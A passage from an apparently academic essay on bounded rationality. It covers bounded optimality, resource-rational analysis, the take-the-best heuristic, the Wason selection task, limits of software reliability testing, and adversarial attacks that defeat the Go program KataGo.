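Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter that could choose from 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They proved that at least one best sequence runs its networks in order of increasing quality, but this still leaves 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about a trillion. Their algorithm builds up the best sequence incrementally, in about 1.3 million steps. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage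 was larger when letters arrived less regularly.

Estimates of each network's quality are enough for the designer. If the networks come from a learning procedure that gets within ε of the best possible ones, and the estimates are off by at most δ, the resulting program is within ε + 2δ of the best. The δ counts twice because the designer might underrate the best sequence and overrate the one chosen instead.

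These results are rigorous but apply to a very simple kind of agent. The sorter handles each letter separately, it can only run ready-made networks in some order, and its choices never affect which letter comes next. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that strict bounded optimality will likely be hard to achieve for more complicated programs.

### Nearly the best program

They therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in computing power. A program l meets the worst-case version if there is some number k such that, for every rival program l′ and every sufficiently high level of complexity n:

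V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

V\* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is machine M made k times faster or given k times the memory. So the program needs only a better machine to do at least as well as any rival in the hardest environments. The average-case version compares average values over the whole class:

V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**)

These definitions make it possible to build a program that works well whatever the time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, and so on, keeping the best result so far. Suppose the ideal program for a task needs 5 seconds. The series matches that program once it finishes the 8-second one, which takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast does this in under 4 seconds. Four times the speed is always enough, because the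 last deadline needed is less than double the ideal program's time, and the earlier deadlines add up to less than the last one.

Computer scientists are used to this kind of compromise, since they usually rate algorithms by how running time grows and ignore constant factors. It is less reassuring for an agent that can't get a faster machine, because the definition puts no upper limit on k. A program that needs a computer a million times faster can qualify, although Russell and Subramanian say they wouldn't be satisfied if k were enormous.

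### Explaining human thought

In a 2020 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar ideas to people. Their method, resource-rational analysis, treats human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources. A researcher first specifies the problem a person is solving, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each operation takes. The researcher then works out which strategy has the highest expected utility after a deduction for that time and effort, compares it with how people behave, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

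This could explain biases such as anchoring. When people estimate a quantity by adjusting from a starting number, they tend to stop too close to it. Suppose the starting number is 100 too low, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the person loses 1 point for each unit of final error and 2 points for each adjustment. The eleventh adjustment is still worth making because it reduces the error from 10.7 to 8.6, which saves about 2.1 points. The twelfth would save only 1.7, so the best strategy is to stop while the estimate is still 8.6 too low. The answer is biased towards the starting number even though the person has used their time as well as possible.

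A common objection is that researchers who can freely choose the penalty for computation can make almost any behaviour look rational. In the stopping problem, stopping after 7 seconds is optimal if the penalty is about 5 per second, and stopping after 23 seconds is optimal if it is about 1. Every stopping time is optimal for some penalty between 0 and 10. To test the theory, researchers have to measure the penalty in some other way, such as by estimating it from one task and using it to predict behaviour in another.

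Critics also ask how people could have found the best strategy, since finding it is often harder than solving the original problem. Evolution and practice may have helped, but neither is guaranteed to lead to the best strategy. Resource-rational analysis seems safer as a source of hypotheses about why people think as they do than as evidence that they think optimally.

### Learning which advice to trust

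Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, instead judge how an agent learns over a long series of decisions. One of their examples is a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose that reward if the digit is 1. Probably nobody can calculate it, so the sensible choice is 0.6.

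In each round of their model, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, from 0 to 1. It can also consult a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward for following the recommendation. The set might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

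- **No overestimation:** the average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most 0 in the long run.
- **Coverage:** for every hypothesis in the set, either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in only finitely many rounds, or the agent keeps testing it by taking the options it recommends, and the total of the rewards minus the promises in those tests falls without limit.

If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get, the agent can ignore it only after following it has repeatedly brought less reward than predicted.

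To see how this leads to good choices, suppose that each round offers a choice between a new, remote digit of π and a certain amount x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the certain amount and promises exactly x. This promise is always met, so the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average 0.5 when this hypothesis is tested, which is slightly more than it promises. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49, and the same is true for every other number below 0.5. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn about as much as the larger of x and 0.5. To do this, it must in nearly every round take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the certain amount when x is above 0.5.

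The criterion also handles a problem much like Skalse's boxes. One option gives a reward of ½, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this situation and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything would know which option it was about to take and prefer the other. But a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of ½ is always right, so an agent that meets the criterion ends up taking that option almost every time.

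This counts as a failure under regret, the measure that Schurz uses, because the other option would have paid 1 in every round in which the agent took the ½. An agent can keep its regret low here only by randomising unpredictably. Oesterheld and colleagues think it is implausible to require low regret, since achieving it can mean earning less. Their criterion uses only the rewards the agent receives, not what the other options would have paid. This seems right for problems that depend on the agent's own program, where it is often unclear what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

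They also show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to the amount in its account. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. If a hypothesis promises 0.9 but earns 0.5, it loses 0.4 every time it wins and soon can't afford to bid.

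Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that it can eventually bid again after a run of bad luck. In round n, for example, the ith hypothesis could get 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total across all hypotheses grows slowly, reaching about 24 after a million rounds. Total bids can exceed total rewards by at most the total allowance, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.000024 a round on average over those rounds.

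The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it consults. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit can't run within that limit. Putnam's argument implies a similar restriction on computable predictors.

If one option in each round reliably pays at least a certain amount, and the agent can identify it quickly enough, the agent learns to earn at least that amount on average. It therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as an evidential agent would. The criterion narrows down behavior much less when two such agents play each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1, they could settle on anything from nearly constant defection to nearly constant cooperation.

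Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how an agent should make the best use of a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours, on any problem it might face. Their own theory requires good performance only in the long run, and only of agents that care just about the reward in the current round. Accepting these limits lets them give a method for building the agent, which bounded optimality doesn't generally provide. An agent can make any finite number of bad choices and still meet the criterion, so the theory doesn't determine which option someone should choose if they will be offered the bet on π only once.

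## Rationality relative to a kind of environment

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a best agent only if every problem counts equally, and no agent faces every problem equally often. A more useful standard defines rationality relative to a class of environments, a weighting of those environments and a measure of success. An agent is rational by this standard if no other agent has a higher weighted average of success across the class. Legg and Hutter use an average of this kind to rank agents. Bounded optimality is a version of this standard that compares only agents that can run on a given machine.

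Suppose Ann travels a lot and often has to guess which of two restaurants is better. Every town has three reviewers, whose mistakes are independent. In some towns, the best-known reviewer is right 85% of the time and the other two are right 55% of the time. In the other towns, all three are right 70% of the time. Ann can follow the best-known reviewer or the majority.

| | Towns with one good reviewer | Towns with three equal reviewers | Average if half her meals are in each | Average if a quarter are in the first kind |
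|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the best-known reviewer | 85% | 70% | 77.5% | 73.8% |
| Follow the majority | 72.3% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 76.9% |

Following the best-known reviewer is better only if more than about 40% of Ann's meals are in the first kind of town. The ranking also depends on how success is measured. If each review Ann reads counts as a loss of two percentage points of accuracy, the scores in the last column become 71.8 for the best-known reviewer and 70.9 for the majority, which reverses the ranking again.

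### One good reason

Psychologists who study ecological rationality look for this kind of fit between a simple rule and its surroundings. Simon compared the structure of a task and the abilities of the person doing it to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues write in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that the success of a mental process depends on how well it fits the environment, and that the process isn't rational or irrational in itself.

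The best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who recognises only one of the cities picks that one. Someone who recognises both goes through a list of cues, starting with the most reliable, stops at the first cue that only one city has, and picks that city. If no cue separates the cities, they guess.

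A cue's reliability, or validity, is how often it points to the larger city when it points to either. If it gives R right answers and W wrong ones:

Validity = R / (R + W)

Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the validity of nine cues for the 83 German cities that had more than 100,000 inhabitants in the early 1990s.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Essen | Dortmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
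| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| Has hosted an exposition | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Major-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no | no | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes | yes | no |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no | yes | yes |
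| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no | no | no |

The first four cues don't separate Hamburg from Cologne. Neither city is the national capital, and both have hosted an exposition, have a major-league team and are on the train line. The fifth cue does separate them, because Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne isn't. Take-the-best therefore picks Hamburg, which was in fact larger, with about 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's roughly 950,000. The next cue would have favoured Cologne, but take-the-best stops at the first cue that separates the cities. Someone who counted cues would have found five in favour of each city and had to guess.

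For Essen and Dortmund, the search ends at the third cue. Only Dortmund has a major-league team, so take-the-best picks Dortmund. This is wrong, because Essen had about 28,000 more people. The soccer cue gives the wrong answer in 13% of the pairs it separates.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the rule on all 3,403 pairs of cities for simulated people who knew different amounts about Germany. The highest score, about 77%, went to people who didn't recognise every city. Ignorance can help even when people know nothing about the cities except some of their names. When these people recognise only one city in a pair, it is the larger one 80% of the time, a figure taken from a survey of 26 Chicago students. If they recognise half the cities, they recognise exactly one city in about half the pairs and guess on the rest, so they score 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If they recognise all the cities, they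 have to guess every time and score 50%.

### Old cases and new ones

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with other methods on 20 real data sets. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) reports that the sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The questions included which of two houses sold for more, which of two professors earned more and which of two cities had more homelessness.

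The main rival was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight and chooses the weights that together best fit the known cases. Another rival simply counted the cues for and against each object. A third rule, called Minimalist, was take-the-best with the cues in random order. The researchers let each method learn from a random half of the objects, then tested it on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, give the average results:

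| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the cases it had learned from but lost nine percentage points on new ones, while take-the-best lost only four. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that experienced decision theorists had guessed take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression on new cases, and none had guessed it would do better.

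These averages depend on a weighting too, since each of the 20 data sets counts equally, and there is no particular reason to think that they represent the problems people face. Ten came from a textbook on regression. The researchers also simplified some of the data. In the homelessness set, for example, they turned five of the six cues from numbers into yes-or-no answers by splitting them at the median, which discarded information that regression could have used. A lead of two or three points under these conditions is good evidence that a very simple rule can compete with standard methods, but weaker evidence that it is generally better.

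### Why ignoring information can help

A method's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

When the method is run on many samples from the same environment, bias is the gap between its average answer and the truth, and variance is how much its answers differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

Suppose a thermometer's readings are right on average but have a variance of 16. A person who accepts each reading as the true temperature has no bias and an average squared error of 16. Another person always answers with the midpoint between the reading and 10 degrees. This halves the effect of each reading, which cuts the variance to 4. If the true temperature is 12, this person's average answer is 11, so the squared bias is 1 and the average squared error is 5. If it is 20, the average answer is 15,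 so the squared bias is 25 and the average squared error is 29. The midpoint method has the lower average squared error as long as the true temperature is within about 7 degrees of 10.

Flexible methods tend to have low bias and high variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of different complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted other days best, because the more complex ones also fitted chance variation in the sample.

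Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring the relations between cues. A more careful version takes them into account by recalculating, after it chooses each cue, the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs still undecided. This version fits known cases better, but each recalculation uses fewer pairs than the last, so the order of the cues depends more on chance. When Gigerenzer and Brighton tested it on new German cities, it did worse than ordinary take-the-best and about as well as much more complicated methods.

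### Where take-the-best fails

Take-the-best works badly when several weaker cues together should outweigh a stronger one. Suppose the best way to compare cities is to add up points for the cues they have. If four cues are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, take-the-best always agrees with the point totals, because each cue is worth more than all the lower ones combined. But if three cues are worth 8, 6 and 5, take-the-best picks a city with only the first cue, which has 8 points, over a city with the other two, which has 11. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues found that only 4 of the 20 data sets had weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1.

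Even with such weights, the rule can fail if it has to learn the order of the cues from a small sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment of this kind, with unrelated cues, in which take-the-best did worse than the more careful version. A small example suggests why. Suppose 16 cities have every combination of the four cues worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, with populations in proportion to their points. The validities of the cues are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. In a small sample, take-the-best can easily put the last two in the wrong order. The careful version has an easier task because, once it has set aside the pairs that the top cue decides, the next cue is right about every remaining pair it separates, and the same is true further down the list. At each step, it only needs to find a cue that is never wrong.

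In another artificial environment, where the cues were closely related, the ordinary rule did better. In both cases the difference came almost entirely from variance. How well take-the-best will do therefore depends on the sample size and the relations between the cues, as well as on whether it could represent the right answer.

More cues generally help the methods that count them. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a theorem that if an environment included every possible imperfect cue, counting would get every comparison right. Another theorem is that take-the-best beats counting in most small environments with few cues, meaning no more than log₂ N cues for N objects. That limit is six for 83 cities, but the German data had nine cues, so this theorem doesn't explain take-the-best's success there.

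### Stronger rivals

In 1999, Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tried a stronger competitor than regression, a Bayesian network, on the same 20 problems. This method estimates which cues depend on one another and combines them by the laws of probability. It needed days of computing time and on average beat take-the-best on new cases by up to three percentage points. A simpler Bayesian method, which treats the cues as independent, performed between the two. That gain might justify days of computing for a bank that makes millions of loans, but it wouldn't for a person choosing a restaurant.

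Another challenge came in 2003, when Nick Chater and three colleagues used the German cities to compare take-the-best with a neural network and three other complex methods. Take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind with larger samples. Brighton then noticed that the test had included the cities the methods had learned from, which favoured methods good at memorising. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

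Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* makes the largest comparison here, covering 51 natural environments. It finds that simple rules can match, and occasionally exceed, the accuracy of a linear rule, which adds up weighted cues. One reason is that many choices are easy. If one city has every cue that the other has and at least one more, any sensible weighting favours it, and so does take-the-best. This makes the success of simple rules less surprising but also less impressive, since almost any reasonable method gives the same answer in such cases.

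### The selection task

Take-the-best relies on facts about a subject, such as which cities have soccer teams. The rules of logic are the same for every subject, but people's ability to follow them varies from one subject to another. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason invented a test of that ability, the selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

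The right answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the K or the 4 could break it. Usually only about one person in ten chooses exactly the right cards, and a common mistake is to choose A and 4.

Richard Griggs and James Cox published a much easier version in 1982. Students in Florida imagined being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for four people and showed "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "22 years old" and "16 years old". The officer needs to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond logically to A and 7. Of 40 students, 29 solved this version and none solved the one with letters and numbers. Concrete content alone wasn't enough, since a version about which transport someone takes to which city didn't help. Griggs and Cox suggested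 that students remembered cases of people breaking the drinking law.

In 1989, Leda Cosmides tested a different explanation, that evolution has given people a specialised ability to detect cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. To rule out memory, she used a rule that no participant could have seen before: if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. One group read that cassava was a prized aphrodisiac reserved for married men, who had tattoos. Another group read a story in which the rule only described which people ate which foods. About 75% of the first group chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, compared with about 21% of the second.

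She then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." The logically correct choices were now the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava. But about two-thirds of those who read the story about a benefit still chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo. Checking these two can reveal cheating but not violations of the rule as worded. So the story hadn't simply made people more logical.

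The experiments leave it unclear how specialised this ability is. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission, whether or not cheating is involved. When they gave people the abstract rule that anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P, about 61% chose the correct cards, although the rule mentions no benefit and no particular subject. Dan Sperber and two colleagues argued in 1995 that people choose whichever cards the wording and the story make relevant. They designed versions of the task that involved no permission or exchange, and most participants solved them.

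The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the versions are different tasks. In the drinking version, the officer looks for someone breaking a law that is in force whatever people do, whereas in the letter version, participants have to find out whether the rule is true. If the tasks differ, people could do better on one without having a special faculty for either. The objection is serious, though it's still hard to attribute everything to memory, because the cassava rule was unfamiliar.

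It is also debatable whether choosing A and 4 is a mistake outside the laboratory. Mike Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the task as a search for useful evidence. Suppose someone wants to know whether everyone who eats a certain rare mushroom falls ill. Questioning healthy people corresponds to turning over the 7, but almost none of them will have eaten the mushroom. Questioning ill people, which corresponds to turning over the 4, is more likely to reveal whether there is a connection. This strategy gives the wrong answer when the rule applies only to the four cards, but it can be a good one in a world where most conditions are rare. Gigerenzer and Goldstein complain that research on the selection task has judged people almost entirely by their consistency, and argue that accuracy and speed in real environments matter more.

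### Knowing which rule to use

An agent with several specialised rules still has to pick the right one for its situation. If Ann doesn't know which kind of town she is in, she can try to tell from the look of the reviews. Suppose half her meals are in each kind of town. She is right 81.7% of the time if she always matches her rule to the town, and 71.2% if she always mismatches them. If she follows the best-known reviewer everywhere, she is right 77.5% of the time. Switching between rules does better than that only if she identifies the kind of town correctly more than about 60% of the time.

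People can learn from experience which strategy suits their environment. In a 2002 experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. After 24 pairs without feedback, one group received feedback that agreed with take-the-best about 90% of the time, and another received feedback that agreed equally often with a rule that weighted and added all the cues. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

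But this was a single task with plenty of feedback and only a few cues. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, ask how evolution, learning or anything else could assemble a whole set of rules that suits an environment. They represent each rule as a list, such as "if the person is smiling, trust them; if not, and they want money, refuse; otherwise, trust them". A similar list selects the rule to use. The set is good enough if it chooses a satisfactory action in at least a certain share of situations.

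With 10 actions and 10 features that a situation may have, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ possible sets. Rich and colleagues prove that finding a good one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. Unless P equals NP, no method can do it quickly in every environment. The number of sets alone doesn't prove this, since some very large collections can be searched quickly. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues published an earlier version of the result in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018).

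The proof converts a known hard problem into a problem about rules. Suppose a county wants to build at most k fire stations so that every village either has one or borders a village that does. For each village, the proof defines a situation in which the right action is "go". It also defines one extra situation in which the right action is "stay". Each village has a cue, which is present in its own situation and those of its neighbours but absent from the extra one. The problem is to find a list of at most k cues that is enough to determine the right action in every situation. Each village's situation must contain at least one cue on the list, because otherwise the listed cues would not distinguish it from the extra situation. Stations built in the villages whose cues are on the list would therefore cover every village. Any quick way to find the list would also be a quick way to place the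 stations.

This simple version requires the list to be right every time, but Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is hard under lower standards too. It remains hard even if a good set of rules is guaranteed to exist, or if the environment changes only one feature, situation or action at a time. A small change in the environment may require rearranging the whole set of rules, so an agent that makes only small improvements can get stuck with a bad set.

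Supporters of simple rules had dismissed rival theories, such as theories that people reason by the laws of probability, because those theories required NP-hard calculations. Rich and colleagues conclude that simple rules have lost this advantage. Each rule is easy to use, but nobody has explained how people came to have the right ones.

One possible reply is that people were lucky. Rich and colleagues compare this to explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that the coin was fair. That is possible, but it's much more likely that something made tails probable. People would also have to be lucky again whenever the environment changed. Another reply is that simple rules obviously work. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. Rich and colleagues answer that researchers choose which rules and environments to study, so successful examples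 don't show that most human thinking works this way or how people found the rules.

The threshold for "good enough" is more open to criticism than they allow. They say that their results hold for any threshold above zero. But if there are only two actions and exactly one is right in each situation, always taking the action that is right more often succeeds at least half the time, so it is easy to find a set of rules that meets a 50% threshold. The results for very low thresholds must depend on environments with many actions, or with situations where no action works.

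A more general reply is that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which may never occur in nature. Rich and colleagues accept this and think the next step is to find which restrictions would make the search quick. Keeping only the selecting list or only the individual rules trivial doesn't help, but a strict limit on both can. With two actions and a single rule that uses at most three of 100 available cues, a computer can easily check the roughly 124 million full-length lists. Take-the-best looks at 2.4 cues on average, so short lists may often be enough for one kind of question, but a rule that short is much less likely to be enough for everything a person has to decide.

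## What testing and simulation can establish

The most direct way to find out whether an agent is rational across a class of problems is to test it on every problem and check every answer. This works for small classes. If each problem consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million problems, and a computer can get through them quickly.

Each extra fact doubles the number of problems, as in Cherniak's truth table. Suppose each problem is a 64-bit number and the agent gets only one wrong. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of these numbers, so a tester running a billion tests a second may need about 585 years to find the mistake. An agent that acts over time is even harder to test, because its choices can depend on everything it has observed. After 100 yes-or-no observations there are about 10³⁰ possible histories, and the same tester would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

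Knowing how the agent works can make a full check much shorter. Suppose an agent should buy a ticket at any price up to $5 and refuse it at any higher price, with the price in cents stored as a 64-bit number. If the tester knows that an agent that refuses one price also refuses every higher price, two tests are enough. An agent that buys at $5.00 must also buy at every lower price, and one that refuses at $5.01 must also refuse at every higher price. But the tester has to learn this rule from the agent's program, because a few tests can't rule out that the agent still buys at one price in the billions.

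Engineers who work with physical objects can often infer how an object will behave in untested cases from how it behaved in tested ones. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will normally hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that programs aren't continuous in this way. They fail on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, rather than because a measurable stress became too great.

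### Testing at random

A tester who can't try every problem can try a random sample. Suppose the agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n and n is large, this is about 5%:

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

After n tests without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. A thousand tests without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%, and a million give 3 in a million. If the agent fails once in n tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

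This method doesn't require knowing how the agent works, and it gives little weight to failures that rarely occur. If all 64-bit numbers are equally likely in use, an agent that fails on only one of them will probably never receive that number.

The bound holds only if the tests resemble the problems the agent will face. If some problems are up to k times as common in use as in the tests, the bound rises to 3k/n. After a million tests without a failure, with k = 10, it is 3 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to a setting, and that nobody yet knew how to predict it in one setting from tests in another.

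The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. This is easy for a program that adds numbers. For a rational agent, the result of a single choice isn't enough, because luck can make a sensible choice turn out badly or a foolish one turn out well, as when someone wins the lottery. The tester has to know what the agent wants and which option would have been best on average for getting it. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about which option that is.

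### Failures too rare to measure

Random tests can establish modest failure rates quickly, but very low ones take far too long. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Aviation authorities have used this failure limit for catastrophic failures in passenger aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

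In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter requirement, that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that only just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

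Slow systems are easier to test. Suppose a system handles only one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. The average wait for a failure then falls to 16 days, because so few inputs arise in ten hours of use that each can be allowed a higher chance of failure. Butler and Finelli say this seldom helps with the systems they have in mind, because a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second and slower systems usually need longer for each input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one useful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Measuring reliability by testing is therefore impossible only for particular combinations of speed and required reliability.

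Butler and Finelli projected how a program would improve as testers corrected each mistake, using data from an earlier experiment in which the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their aviation standard after 23 corrections. But finding the last of those mistakes would take about 340,000 years of testing, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

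Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The mistakes that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the rest take longer to find and matter less.

They also calculate what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is:

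t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. A more favourable prior leads to a more favourable conclusion, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. For example, to conclude that a program will typically run for a million hours before failing, someone willing to test it for only 1,000 hours has to believe this almost from the start.

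A designer can't safely estimate how often several modestly reliable agents will all fail by multiplying their failure rates, because they may fail on the same problems. Suppose each of two agents fails on 1% of problems. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of problems. But if all the failures occur within a difficult 2% of problems, and each agent has a 50% chance of failing on each of those, both fail on 0.5% of all problems, which is 50 times as often. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar pattern when they ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

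### Opponents that look for mistakes

The 3/n bound describes an average over the problems that a tester samples, so it does not apply when someone chooses problems because the agent gets them wrong. Suppose an agent fails on one problem in ten million and passes a million random tests. An opponent who finds one of the failing problems can present it repeatedly, and the agent will fail every time, so k in the earlier formula has no limit.

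Something similar happened with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than any person. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program improves on these suggestions by searching through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reported two weaknesses in KataGo. Many players had used the program for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as is known, none had discovered either weakness.

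Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Their program started from random play, learned only from games against KataGo, and faced stronger versions as it improved. It could make only legal moves.

The first winning strategy was to trick KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the strategy took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, the strategy lost all 1,000 games.

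They trained a new opponent against the corrected version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training had. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often put its own chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. The strategy also worked on the original version, without the rule about passing:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
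|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. Yet the opponent that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs, so its wins didn't come from playing Go well. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the opponent's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server.

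In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where someone was carrying out this attack. The old opponent then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. By the 3/n rule, its chance of winning was at most about 6%. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching far more positions per move. The bound was correct for the opponent that played the 50 games, but it didn't cover one that could keep learning.

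In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: training it on hand-constructed positions, training it against a series of newly trained opponents, and changing the design of its network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none stopped opponents trained against the defended program. On their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers report the more hopeful result that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy. They think it might be possible to build a working defence on this.

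The cycle of repair and defeat resembles the series of exceptions to XDT, the theory that loses on Skalse's boxes, but only Skalse's construction guarantees that another losing problem always exists. Go is a finite game, so some strategy gets the best result that any player could force, whatever the opponent does. Finding that strategy is far beyond any computer, but the KataGo experiments don't show that each repair must fail. Wang and colleagues found that beating the repaired program took more computing per win than before, and suggest that much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much computing to be practical.

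Searching for an agent's failures before an opponent does is therefore a useful test. But if the search finds nothing, the tester can't use the 3/n rule, because the searched problems aren't a random sample. The result shows only that this search method, with this much computing, didn't find a failure.

### Why no program can check every agent

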